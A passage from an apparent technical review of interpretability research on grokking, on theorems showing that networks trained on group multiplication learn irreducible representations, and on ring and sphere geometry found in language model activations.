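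| Passes through the training data | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the middle period, the ordinary training and held-out losses barely change, but the excluded loss shows that the network is switching from memorised answers to the circles. The network's total squared weight also falls during this period. The jump comes only in the last period, when the weights shrink sharply and the network loses what it had memorised. Until then, the memorised part probably gives unseen pairs extra scores unrelated to the right answer, and these can outweigh the contribution of the circles.

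In this network, most of the structure formed thousands of passes before the jump. But both measures require the frequencies of the finished network, so researchers can't use them to forecast a jump during training. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when a jump will come.

### Neurons that agree on an irrep

*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) used a measure that requires knowing the group but not the finished network. It averages each hidden neuron's activation over all input pairs with the same answer, which gives one number for each group element. The neuron's strongest irrep is the one that accounts for most of the variation in these numbers. The score is the share of neurons whose strongest irrep is the most common one, rescaled so that chance agreement gives about 0 and full agreement gives 1. A network counts as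 synchronised once its score has stayed at 0.5 or more for 500 steps.

Sivasankar trained 20 two-layer transformers on each of nine tasks: six groups, and multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113. All but one of the 180 networks grokked.

Multiplication is a useful control because the usual order of the numbers hides its group structure. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. If the numbers are placed around a circle in this order, called discrete-logarithm order, multiplying by 3 moves one step, and multiplying any two numbers adds their steps from 1. For example, 2 is two steps from 1 and 6 is three steps, and their product is 5, which is five steps. Sivasankar scored the same activations with the answers in discrete-logarithm order, in their natural order and in random orders, so only the order differed.

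| Modulus | Synchronised before grokking, discrete-logarithm order | Mean lead in steps | Synchronised before grokking, natural order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 19 of 20 | 1,960 | 1 of 18 |
| 97 | 17 of 19 | 1,237 | 1 of 11 |
| 113 | 13 of 20 | 405 | 0 of 18 |

The totals leave out networks that never synchronised in that order. Discrete-logarithm order reached the threshold before both alternatives in 59 of the 60 networks.

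Some of this advantage exists before training. Sivasankar scored 200 untrained networks for each task. At modulus 97, the scores of 95 per cent of them were below 0.24 in discrete-logarithm order and below 0.05 in natural order, so a threshold of 0.5 is easier to reach in discrete-logarithm order. When Sivasankar instead required the same rise above each untrained level, discrete-logarithm order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks at every modulus.

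The results for the six groups were less uniform. On $S_5$, all 20 networks synchronised before they grokked, and ten did so before they had fitted their training data. On a product of cyclic groups with 72 elements, only ten of 20 synchronised first, with a mean lead of 275 steps. The clearest failure was $D_{16}$, the group of symmetries of a regular 16-sided polygon. All 19 networks that grokked synchronised first, but once Sivasankar required equal rises, scores based on the irreps rose no earlier than scores based on random orders. About half of the variation in these networks' averaged activations lay in one-dimensional irreps, which the measure excludes for groups where the order of multiplication matters.

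Synchronisation before grokking is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anything that changes early in training will precede a late jump. All 179 networks had also memorised their training pairs before they grokked, and on average memorisation had a longer lead than synchronisation. The time of synchronisation was only weakly related to when a particular network grokked, with a rank correlation of 0.18 across seeds. The comparison between orders is more informative, since memorisation is the same for every reading of the same activations.

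It is also unclear how much the synchronised layer matters to the answer. In one earlier network trained on addition, removing that layer lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, while removing any other component lowered it by at least 88.

### Structure that arrives later

Other measures keep changing long after the jump. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked the effective rank of the embedding, which estimates how many directions the embedding vectors fill. The networks had no attention and learned modular arithmetic under different limits on the size of their weights. Under one limit, the effective rank was about 48 when the network grokked and eventually fell to about 12. Under a slightly tighter limit, the network generalised only partly, and its effective rank was similar at the transition, about 46, but fell only to about 42.

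The rank kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after the jump. This later fall was smaller in transformers, where the rank at the jump was typically 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value. Network design also affects the timing. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales activations, to an otherwise identical transformer reduced the share of the compression completed by the jump from 87 to 25 per cent.

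Low rank isn't group structure in itself, although a network that keeps only a few circles will have low rank. Truong cites more directly relevant work by Tang and colleagues, who found that loops in the embedding became prominent about 1,000 steps after test accuracy rose. A plot of the embedding at the time accuracy rises may therefore show no clean circle, even if the network's outputs already depend on the right frequencies.

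### Longer expressions in a group

In *Learning Words in Groups*, Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025) trained networks to take two group elements, $a$ and $b$, and compute expressions longer than the product $ab$, called words. One example is $aba$, which means $a$ times $b$ times $a$. With enough neurons in a single hidden layer, the networks learned every combination of word and group tested, and they often grokked.

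Some of the results, each from 20 runs, appear below. "Long" stands for $aba^{-1}ba^2b^3ab^{-1}$. $D_8$ is the group of symmetries of a regular octagon, $S_4$ is the group of permutations of four objects, and $M_5(2)$ is another group where the order of multiplication matters.

| Group (elements) | Word | Hidden neurons, activation | Pairs used for training | Median held-out accuracy | Terms needed, at most |
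|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D_8$ (16) | $a^2b$ | 48, ReLU | 80% | 92% | 52 |
| $D_8$ (16) | long | 32, square | 60% | 100% | 40 |
| $S_4$ (24) | $aba$ | 64, square | 70% | 98% | 342 |
| $M_5(2)$ (32) | $aba$ | 64, ReLU | 70% | 100% | 152 |
| $M_5(2)$ (32) | $a^2b$ | 64, square | 50% | 100% | 152 |
| $M_5(2)$ (32) | long | 64, ReLU | 50% | 99.6% | 48 |

The last column measures how far the answer table can be compressed. One can write the table as a sum of terms, each the product of a function of $a$, a function of $b$ and a function of the candidate answer. Without exploiting structure, this could take one term for each pair, or 1,024 terms for the group with 32 elements. Shutman and colleagues used irreps to show that far fewer are often enough. In a version of the network whose hidden neurons multiply their two inputs, each neuron supplies exactly one term. When the researchers trained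 this version, its weights separated into blocks that largely matched the irreps in their decompositions. Ordinary networks showed the same pattern with more noise.

A word's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. On the group with 32 elements, the long word simplifies to $a^3b^4$. Because $b^4$ takes only four different values, the table is highly repetitive, and the network only has to distinguish four classes of $b$.

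Shutman and colleagues report that the share of pairs a network needs depends on the group, the word and the number of hidden neurons. The runs in the table also differ in activation function, so they don't separate these effects, and a success with 70 per cent of the pairs does not mean that 50 per cent would have failed. The contrast is sharper with $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, which has no such structure to exploit. Power and colleagues found that networks trained on 95 per cent of the pairs for this operation memorised them but did not generalise within the training budget.

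### Cause, by-product or economy

Group structure might cause generalisation, merely accompany it, or arise because weight decay favours solutions with small weights. The first and third explanations are compatible. A memorising network has to store something for every training pair, while the circles handle all pairs with the same weights. If weight decay therefore favours the circles, and they also work on unseen pairs, then weight decay explains why the network adopts the structure, and the structure explains why its answers are right. This would also account for the longer delay with less data, because memorising fewer pairs requires smaller weights.

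There is good evidence that weight decay plays this role in the addition networks. Nanda and colleagues found that reducing it made grokking take much longer, and that their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. But weight decay can't be necessary in general, because the division network grokked without it. Shutman and colleagues also saw grokking in networks trained by plain gradient descent with no added penalty. Instabilities in the optimiser may have a similar effect to explicit regularisation, a possible explanation that Nanda and colleagues attribute to Thilak and colleagues.

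The delay can also occur without any group, so a delayed jump alone doesn't show that a network has found one. According to *Omnigrok* (2022), overfitted solutions have large weights, and in that region the training loss is a poor guide to the test loss. A network can reach such a solution quickly and then take a long time to leave it. The paper reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, though the effect was weaker than on arithmetic and the training set-up was slightly unusual.

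A network can have some group structure without generalising. In the $S_5$ network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed in detail, the sign irrep appeared after about 250 passes through the data and the standard irrep only after about 50,000. The sign irrep gives the correct parity of a product, but 60 of the 120 permutations share each parity, so a network with nothing else would get about one unseen product in 60 right. To generalise, a network needs enough irreps to identify the answer, and its output must keep depending on them. Truong cites experiments by Prakash and Martin in which test accuracy eventually fell back to chance while training accuracy stayed perfect.

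Generalisation without the structure is harder to establish. Seven of Sivasankar's 20 modulo-113 networks synchronised only at or after the jump. However, the measure can miss structure, because averaging over pairs with the same answer may cancel a neuron's activity. Power and colleagues trained a network to divide $x$ by $y$ when $y$ is odd and to subtract $y$ from $x$ when $y$ is even. This rule is not a group operation, although each half is built from one, and they did not examine how the network computed it.

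Removing the circles from the finished addition network destroys its answers on both familiar and unseen pairs, so the network does causally depend on them. This doesn't establish that the formation of the circles triggers the jump in held-out accuracy. The excluded loss suggests that the circles can be largely complete while held-out accuracy is still poor, in which case the timing of the jump depends at least as much on how fast the memorised part disappears. Testing this would require adding or removing the structure partway through training while leaving weight decay alone. An earlier version of Sivasankar's paper called synchronisation a causal precursor of grokking, but the experiment behind that claim changed the weight decay and did not manipulate synchronisation, and Sivasankar has withdrawn the claim.

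## Proofs that training on a group operation produces irreducible representations

Networks trained on a group's multiplication table repeatedly learn weights built from irreps, although their inputs don't describe the group. Experiments establish this only for the groups, network sizes and random initialisations that researchers have tried. Since 2023, several theorems have explained it for whole families of groups, but they simplify the network. Most of them concern two-layer networks, which have one layer of weights into the hidden neurons and one out of them.

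### The weights with the largest margin

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked which weights would solve the task best, leaving aside how training might find them. They judged a network by its margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer, at the pair of inputs where this difference is smallest. Larger weights increase the margin, so they compared networks whose weights have the same total size. They relied on a theorem by Wei and colleagues about the weights that minimise cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing among several answers, plus a penalty on large weights. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the margin of these weights approaches the largest possible for their size.

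The hidden neurons in their proof square their input instead of applying a ReLU. A neuron looks up one number $u_a$ for the left element and one number $v_b$ for the right, and computes

$$(u_a + v_b)^2 = u_a^2 + 2u_av_b + v_b^2.$$

The middle term supplies the multiplication that modular addition needs. For addition modulo $p$ with at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, Morwani and colleagues proved that in every network with the largest margin, each neuron's weights contain a single frequency and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. Weights that mix many frequencies can also produce the correct output for every pair, but with a smaller margin. For permutation groups and other groups whose irreps can be written using only real numbers, the corresponding features are irreps.

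The result about single neurons matches what researchers find in trained networks. The result about the whole set of neurons matches less well, since the transformer of Nanda and colleagues used only five of its 56 frequencies. That network had attention and ReLU neurons, and its penalty differed from the one in the proof. The proof penalises the sum of the cubes of the neurons' lengths, whereas ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of the squares. Doubling all of a squaring neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight, and multiplies its penalty by eight under cubes but only four under squares. Ordinary weight decay therefore penalises a few strong neurons less than many weak ones, which may partly explain why trained networks use so few frequencies.

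*Harmonics of Learning* (2023) starts from a different premise, that the learner is invariant to a group, and proves that such a learner must contain the group's Fourier features. For general groups, irreps take the place of frequencies. The connection is plausible because shifting a pattern around a cycle changes the phase of each Fourier mode but not its size. The result covers a broad class of models rather than one architecture, but it assumes invariance, so it doesn't explain why training would produce it.

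### Each neuron settles on one irrep

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved that training itself leads to irreps, for any finite group. Their network also has squaring neurons. Each group element has its own input, so a neuron consists of three lists with one number per element: $\theta^1$ for the left input, $\theta^2$ for the right input and $\xi$ for the candidate answers. Given the inputs $g$ and $h$, it adds

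$$s\,\xi(c)\,\big(\theta^1(g)+\theta^2(h)\big)^2$$

to the logit of candidate $c$, where $s$ is a scale factor.

Training uses the complete table and has two stages. In the first, $s$ stays small and fixed while the lists change direction but keep length 1. They follow gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In the second stage, the lists stay fixed and $s$ grows.

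The main theorem is that, at the end of the first stage, each neuron keeps only a single nontrivial irrep and its complex conjugate, with probability one over the random starting lists. The trivial irrep maps every element to 1. The conjugate remains because the weights are real numbers. For the months, frequencies 1 and 11 are conjugates, so a neuron that keeps both still keeps only one circle.

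For a commutative group, the strength of an irrep in a list is one complex number, with a size and a phase. For the standard irrep of $S_5$, it is a 4-by-4 matrix of coefficients. The theorem says that this matrix ends up with rank one, which means that two vectors of four numbers determine all sixteen entries. It also says that the three lists align. If the irrep $\rho$ has real matrices, this means that they share their vectors and, up to scale, take the form

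$$\theta^1(g)=\mathbf{w}^{\top}\rho(g)\mathbf{v},\qquad \theta^2(h)=\mathbf{v}^{\top}\rho(h)\mathbf{u},\qquad \xi(c)=\mathbf{w}^{\top}\rho(c)\mathbf{u}.$$

Wu and colleagues found weights of the same form in trained ReLU networks, but one of the two vectors always came from a $\rho$-set. The theorem doesn't restrict the vectors this way, so it accounts for the irreps but not the cosets.

The shared vectors may explain how neurons can multiply matrices. The middle term of the square contains $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\rho(g)\mathbf{v}\,\mathbf{v}^{\top}\rho(h)\mathbf{u}$. If the vectors $\mathbf{v}$ of different neurons point evenly in all directions, then $\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^{\top}$ averages to a multiple of the identity matrix, which leaves a multiple of $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\rho(gh)\mathbf{u}$. If $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{w}$ are also evenly and independently spread, the total score for $c$ becomes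 a multiple of $\operatorname{tr}(\rho(gh)\rho(c^{-1}))$, the score that Chughtai and colleagues proposed. For non-commutative groups, He and colleagues leave open how the neurons are distributed. When they trained a network on a non-commutative group of 21 elements, the coefficient matrices approached rank one, the lists aligned and accuracy reached 100 per cent.

### Why training ends there

While $s$ is small, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability. Training then approximately maximises the difference between the right answer's logit and the average logit. Each neuron adds its own term to this difference, so the neurons train independently.

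The proof rewrites each list in terms of irreps. For a commutative group, write $A_k$, $B_k$ and $C_k$ for the sizes of frequency $k$ in the left, right and output lists, and $\alpha_k$, $\beta_k$ and $\gamma_k$ for its phases. The approximate loss falls as the following quantity, which He and colleagues call an energy, rises:

$$\Omega=\sum_k A_kB_kC_k\cos(\alpha_k+\beta_k-\gamma_k).$$

The cosine is largest when the output phase equals the sum of the two input phases, which is the alignment in the theorem. Because the lengths are fixed, the energy is higher when the lists use a single frequency. If each list divides its squared length equally among $n$ frequencies, every size shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt n$ and every product by $n\sqrt n$. The $n$ products together give $1/\sqrt n$ of the energy available from one frequency, which is 71 per cent for two frequencies. For larger irreps,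 the energy uses products of coefficient matrices, and by the same arithmetic it is higher when those matrices have rank one.

This identifies the highest points, but a flow that climbs the energy could still come to rest somewhere lower. The proof therefore goes through all the other equilibria:

- **Negative energy.** For each irrep, one can compare its squared size in the three lists. If the energy stayed negative, any differences would grow exponentially, which is impossible for lists of fixed length. The flow could therefore end at such an equilibrium only if the differences were zero at the start, and a random start has probability zero of meeting that condition. A related argument excludes equilibria where only the trivial irrep is left.
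- **Several irreps, or a matrix of higher rank.** These equilibria are like mountain passes, where the ground is level but at least one direction leads uphill. The starting points from which the flow ends exactly at such a pass have zero total volume. The same applies to equilibria where non-trivial irreps remain but the energy is zero.

Only the equilibria with a single irrep, rank-one matrices and positive energy are left.

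The theorem applies to the approximate loss. He and colleagues show that the exact and approximate flows stay close for any fixed length of time if $s$ is small enough, but their bound grows exponentially with time, and the theorem describes the limit of infinite time. The theorem also simplifies training by treating the directions and the scale separately. Even so, it is a stronger result than the one on margins, because it follows the weights from a random start. The two results are closely related because the energy measures an average margin, which subtracts the mean logit from the right answer's logit, rather than the highest wrong logit.

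### Which irrep a neuron learns

Random initialisation determines which irrep each neuron keeps. The earlier paper *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a lottery. A frequency grows faster when it is already large and when its phases are nearly aligned, so a small initial advantage compounds. If all frequencies start at the same size, the neuron keeps the one with the best-aligned phases. The later paper proves that, for commutative groups whose only self-conjugate irrep is the trivial one, the neuron keeps the frequency that starts largest if all phases start aligned.

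For non-commutative groups, random initialisation seems to favour large irreps. On $S_4$, a neuron can reach an energy $\sqrt3$ times as high with a one-dimensional irrep as with a three-dimensional one. But a three-dimensional irrep has nine coefficients and a one-dimensional irrep has only one, so the three-dimensional irrep receives about nine times as much of a random list's squared length. In the experiments of He and colleagues, neurons ended up with the larger irreps more often.

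Yet when Chughtai and colleagues trained ReLU networks with weight decay on part of the $S_5$ multiplication table, the networks never learned the largest irrep. The lottery therefore describes independent neurons well, but it can't yet predict which irreps a realistic network will use.

### How the neurons vote

For commutative groups, the proofs also cover how the neurons combine. In this version, both inputs use the same list. For addition modulo $p$, a trained neuron with frequency $k$ and phase $\phi$ has input weights proportional to $\cos(w_kx+\phi)$ and output weights proportional to $\cos(w_kc+2\phi)$. Its contribution to the logit of $c$ is proportional to

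$$\cos^2\!\big(w_k(a-b)/2\big)\,\cos^2\!\big(w_k(a+b)/2+\phi\big)\,\cos(w_kc+2\phi).$$

Only the last factor depends on $c$, so a neuron ranks the candidates in the same order for every pair of inputs, and the inputs change only the size of its contribution to their scores. For a given distance between $a$ and $b$, the neurons that contribute most are those whose last factor equals 1 at the correct answer, $c=a+b$. The first factor reduces the contributions for some pairs, like the distance factor in the pizza algorithm.

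A single neuron is unreliable, but the errors largely cancel if every frequency is equally common and the phases are evenly spread. The total logit is then proportional to

$$-1+\tfrac{p}{2}[c=a+b]+\tfrac{p}{4}[c=2a]+\tfrac{p}{4}[c=2b],$$

where a bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo $p$ and 0 otherwise. For 2 + 3 modulo 7, candidate 5 gets 2.5, candidates 4 and 6 get 0.75 and the rest get −1. The false peaks at 4 and 6 come from the squares of the individual inputs, which survive the averaging because both inputs share a phase. The right answer still has the highest logit, and increasing $s$ in the second stage brings its probability as close to 1 as desired.

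He and colleagues proved that, for commutative groups in which only the trivial irrep is its own conjugate, random starts produce this even spread in the limit of infinitely many neurons. That condition excludes the months, because frequency 6 is its own conjugate. For non-commutative groups, they have only experimental evidence that the vote always gives the right answer.

The earlier paper tested the value of varied frequencies and phases by constructing networks with 128 neurons and equal weight sizes. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and below $10^{-14}$ with all of them. Restricting the phases to a fifth of the circle raised the loss to 4.82, even with every frequency present. Variety therefore lowers the loss for a fixed number of neurons, although larger weights can partly make up for a lack of it.

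### Longer sequences and deeper networks

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extended the task to the product of a sequence of $k$ group elements. Their two-layer network raises its hidden inputs to powers up to the $k$th and is trained to minimise squared error, starting from weights close to zero. They proved that it learns one irrep at a time.

Most neurons are nearly inactive at first, and each one slowly turns towards the part of the answer that the network still gets wrong. When some neurons become active, they reduce the error and change what is left for the others to learn. The order in which the network learns the irreps depends on the vector that encodes the group elements, because some irreps are stronger in it than others. With a separate input for each element of a commutative group, all frequencies are equally strong, so chance determines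 the order.

To learn the task perfectly, this network needs a number of hidden neurons that grows exponentially with $k$, because it has to build products from powers of sums. Two squares are enough for a product of two numbers, since $4xy=(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2$, but a product of three needs four cubes, and each further factor doubles the number of powers.

Deeper networks can avoid this growth because a product of group elements can be bracketed in any way. A recurrent network, which reads its input one element at a time, can keep a running product and finish in $k$ steps. A network with several layers can multiply neighbouring pairs, then pairs of the results, so eight elements take three rounds. Marchetti and colleagues constructed such networks, but the construction does not prove that training would find them.

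None of these results proves that gradient training produces irreps in a network deeper than two layers. The margin theorem and the single-irrep theorem both depend on treating neurons separately. Another layer would combine the neurons' outputs, so a proof would have to analyse them together. The guarantee for invariant learners applies to deeper networks, but it is not about training.

### Training with held-out pairs

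The single-irrep theorem assumes that the network is trained on every pair of group elements. This leaves no pairs for testing, so the theorem proves nothing directly about generalisation. The proof also relies on having every pair to keep the irreps separate, because their cross terms cancel only in a sum over all pairs.

The earlier paper on modular addition examined incomplete tables, but only by experiment. He and colleagues trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons on three quarters of the 529 pairs modulo 23, with weight decay, and divided the run into three stages:

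1. The network memorises the training pairs. Held-out accuracy reaches about 70 per cent, but only because the network treats $a+b$ and $b+a$ identically and has seen the mirror images of many held-out pairs. It fails on pairs whose mirror image is also missing. Each neuron already has a dominant frequency, mixed with traces of others.
2. The weights continue to grow while weight decay removes the weaker frequencies, and the held-out loss drops sharply.
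3. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominates. The weights shrink, and held-out accuracy slowly approaches 100 per cent.

This may help explain the early structure that Nanda and colleagues measured. The competition between frequencies begins while the network is memorising, and the missing pairs distort its result without preventing it. However, in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the total weight was already falling before the held-out loss dropped, whereas here it was still rising during the drop. Generalisation can therefore begin without the total weight shrinking. He and colleagues say that a rigorous analysis of training with held-out pairs, including the delay in grokking, is an open problem.

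## Circles, curves and spheres found in language models

A language model learns from ordinary text to predict the next token (a word or part of one), and nobody chooses a group for it to learn. Researchers have nevertheless found rings, curves, maps and a sphere in the activations of such models. Most of their evidence supports the shape claim, some of it also supports the use claim, and very little supports the action claim.

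### Maps and timelines

Early work mostly looked for concepts along straight lines in activation space. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected names of places and events whose coordinates or dates are known. They ran each name through Llama 2 and recorded the residual stream, the running activation vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. They then fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or the date. The results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, were:

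| Names | Number | $R^2$ | Error, similar names in the fit | Error, whole block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.91 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.86 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.36 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.84 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.89 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.75 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

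$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the true values that the probe accounts for on new names. The error for Paris is the share of names whose predicted position is closer to Paris's true position than the prediction for Paris is. Guessing gives an error of 0.5.

A probe could reach a high $R^2$ even if the model had no map and recorded only which country each place is in, because the probe could give every place its country's average latitude and longitude. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one whole country, state, borough, century, decade or year at a time. The last column shows that the errors for places rose but stayed below 0.5, while those for dates hardly changed. The probes tended to place a missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence for a map, because features for larger regions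 could produce the same result.

A probe also reads only a few directions in the activations, so its success is slightly weaker evidence than a claim about their overall shape requires. One projection of the activations can look like a map while the full set looks quite different.

There is some evidence that models use their representations of dates. In the 7-billion-parameter model, Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron that tracked release dates. When they fixed its activation at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book came out. Modell saw a similar effect when moving activations along a curve of release dates, but neither result is evidence of group structure.

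### Rings of days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for concepts that need more than one direction to represent. They used sparse autoencoders, models trained to rebuild activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers usually interpret each direction as one concept.

Sparse autoencoders don't represent circles neatly. Two directions are enough to describe a circle's plane, but both would be active at almost every point, and training penalises active directions. An autoencoder with spare capacity therefore learns many directions around the circle and uses only the nearest few for each point, as Engels and colleagues confirmed on artificial circles. Neighbouring directions are similar, so a circle in the activations should produce a cluster of similar directions among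 those the autoencoder learns.

They sorted the roughly 25,000 directions of an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, into 1,000 clusters. They then rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and plotted the principal components. Of the about 500 clusters they inspected, one contained the days of the week, one the months and one the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a ring. The ring usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured how strongly the cluster was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

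In Mistral 7B, a larger open-weights model, they inspected about 2,000 clusters and found the days and months again, but no other clear examples. Words for the seasons lay among the months, with "winter" between December and January. They also took the plane that best separated the seven days and placed other phrases on it. For example, "very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" lay towards Tuesday. This is good evidence for the claim about shape, because these phrases weren't used to choose the plane.

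### Irreducible features are not irreps

A two-dimensional plot may show two unrelated one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if its coordinates can be rotated and shifted so that it splits in one of two ways. The parts may be statistically independent, as they suggest is true of latitude and longitude for place names. Or the feature may be a mixture, in which one part is constant for a group of inputs, as when each breed of dog has its own direction and only one is active at a time. A circle can't be split in either way. Its coordinates are not independent, because a first coordinate of 1 forces the second to be 0, and it is not a mixture, because no straight line meets it at more than two points.

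Real activations are noisy, so the researchers replaced the strict definition with two scores. One is the lowest mutual information (a measure of statistical dependence) between the two coordinates over 1,000 rotations. The other is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight band. When they combined the scores, the days ranked 9th of the 1,000 clusters, the years 15th and the months 28th. The months ranked 105th when the scores were combined a second way. Engels and colleagues don't know whether the other high-scoring clusters have a meaning they failed to recognise.

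Irreducible features and irreducible representations of a group are different concepts. Whether a feature is irreducible depends on how the model's inputs are distributed, while whether a representation is irreducible depends only on how the group acts. If a model placed the dates of the year on both the frequency-1 and the frequency-2 circle, the group representation would split into two irreducible representations, one for each circle. The feature would still be irreducible, because the date determines the position on both circles and both are always active.

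An irreducible feature may also have no group structure. The years of the twentieth century scored well, but 1900 doesn't follow 1999, so their ring has no cycle of shifts to represent. Engels and colleagues considered another definition, based on interventions, which they relate to irreducible representations, but they didn't use it for the search because it requires choosing a set of prompts first.

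### Calendar arithmetic

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these rings by giving them prompts such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of 144 questions about months and 29 of 49 about weekdays, and Mistral 7B correctly answered 125 and 31. GPT-2's activations also contain both rings, but it correctly answered only 10 and 8, close to what guessing would give, so having the rings is not enough for a model to do calendar arithmetic.

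Mistral gave the wrong month 19 times. Seventeen of those answers were one month early and one was a month late. A small error in an angle would produce mistakes like these, but so would miscounting through a list of months.

The researchers then moved the activations around the ring. For the prompt "Two days from Monday is", they found a plane in the activations at the token "Monday" where the days lie on a circle, and replaced Monday's point with Thursday's. They set the part of the activation outside the plane to its average over all the prompts. If the model uses the circle, it should now favour Saturday over Wednesday.

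They made 294 such substitutions for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In the early layers of both Mistral and Llama, the substitution changed the output almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the new day or month. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the starting day or month to the end of the prompt.

They had found the plane by fitting the first five principal components to a circle with the correct labels. Because there are only seven days to place, such a fit can turn many arrangements into a rough circle. A second version of the test is more convincing because it used the plane from Mistral's sparse autoencoder, which they had found without calendar labels. In layer 8, this version left the new answer's logit an average of 2.01 above the original answer's, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. The autoencoder's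 plane worked better than the fitted one in nearby layers. In layer 6, it gave a difference of 2.32, while the plane fitted in layer 8 left the two logits almost equal.

This is good evidence that the models use the ring. It also partly supports the action claim, because moving from Monday's point to Thursday's is a rotation by three sevenths of a turn, and the model's preferred answer tends to shift by three days. But this doesn't show that the model performs a rotation when it adds two days. A model could divide the circle into seven slices, look up the answer for each slice and number of days, and respond to the substitution in the same way.

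Engels and colleagues found a second ring in Mistral's later layers, which gave the position of the answer. It became visible after they subtracted what the starting day and the number of days each explained separately. They suggest that the model may use something like the clock or pizza algorithm to get from one ring to the other, but they didn't test this. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, say that models solve these problems by rotating the circle, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

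### What distance along a curve means

Modell and colleagues proposed that when activations lie on a manifold such as a ring or a curve, distance along it is proportional to distance between the values of the concept, for example the number of days between two dates.

Their argument starts with activation vectors scaled to length 1. It assumes that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two vectors depends only on the distance $d$ between the values, through some smooth function $g(d^2)$. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. When $d$ is small, $g(d^2)$ is close to $1 + g'(0)\,d^2$, where $g'(0)$ is negative, so

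$$\text{straight-line distance} \approx \sqrt{2-2g(d^2)} \approx \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;d.$$

A path along the manifold is made up of many such small steps, so its length is a fixed multiple of the length of the matching path through the concept. This ratio may not hold for the straight-line distance between far-apart points, because the manifold may bend between them.

Modell and colleagues tested this on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small. The years came in almost perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were farther apart. The researchers then measured each year by the logarithm of how long it came before 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, 1990 and 1999 are nearly five times as far apart as 1900 and 1909, and the distances between years had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve. The researchers chose this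 scale after the ordinary one had failed, so it describes the curve well but did not predict it.

For the dates of the year, the correlation was 0.97 when distance was measured around a yearly cycle. Colours fitted a wheel of hues less well. Both sets of vectors were the final outputs of an OpenAI model that turns whole texts into vectors, so they are not evidence about the internal activations of a language model. The fit also required projecting the vectors onto their first few principal components. The discarded components often had clear structure too, which suggests that similarity in the model depends on more than the number of days between two dates.

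Even perfect proportionality would mean only that "one day later" moves every date the same distance along the loop. This is possible on any closed loop, however irregularly it bends, so it would not establish a linear group action. For a single matrix to move all the dates, the loop would also have to bend in the same way everywhere, which Modell and colleagues did not test.

### The night sky

The rings and timelines above have intrinsic dimension one. Berdnikov and Liokumovich looked for a surface, using the positions of 188 objects in the night sky: 85 bright stars, the 88 official constellations and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They put each object's name into 25 prompts, such as "in star atlases X lies close to", and ran the prompts through seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters.

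They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt and reduced it to its first eight principal components. For each object, they fitted a linear regression from these components to positions on a sphere using all the other objects, then predicted the position of the one left out. In six of the seven models, the best $R^2$ was between 65 and 85 per cent, and the lowest median error was between 12 and 21 degrees. Random guesses would have a median error of 90 degrees, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees.

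A regression on eight components has too few adjustable weights to memorise 188 positions. But leaving out one object is an easier test than leaving out a whole country, the test Gurnee and Tegmark used. When Betelgeuse is left out, the fit still includes Orion and several of its other bright stars. The results therefore don't show how well the sphere would predict positions in a region of the sky with no fitted objects.

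The models might instead represent the sky as a flat chart. Astronomers give positions as right ascension and declination, which are the sky's versions of longitude and latitude. On a chart with these axes, neighbouring stars on either side of the line of zero right ascension would lie at opposite edges.

To test for a flat chart, Berdnikov and Liokumovich expressed the squared distances between objects in the first eight components as a weighted sum of squared distances along each coordinate of the sphere and the chart. One of the sphere's coordinates is almost identical to declination, so declination could not distinguish the two shapes, but right ascension could. The weight on right ascension was zero or negative, while the other two coordinates of the sphere had large weights. This is good evidence against a flat chart in those eight components, though one could exist elsewhere in the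 activations.

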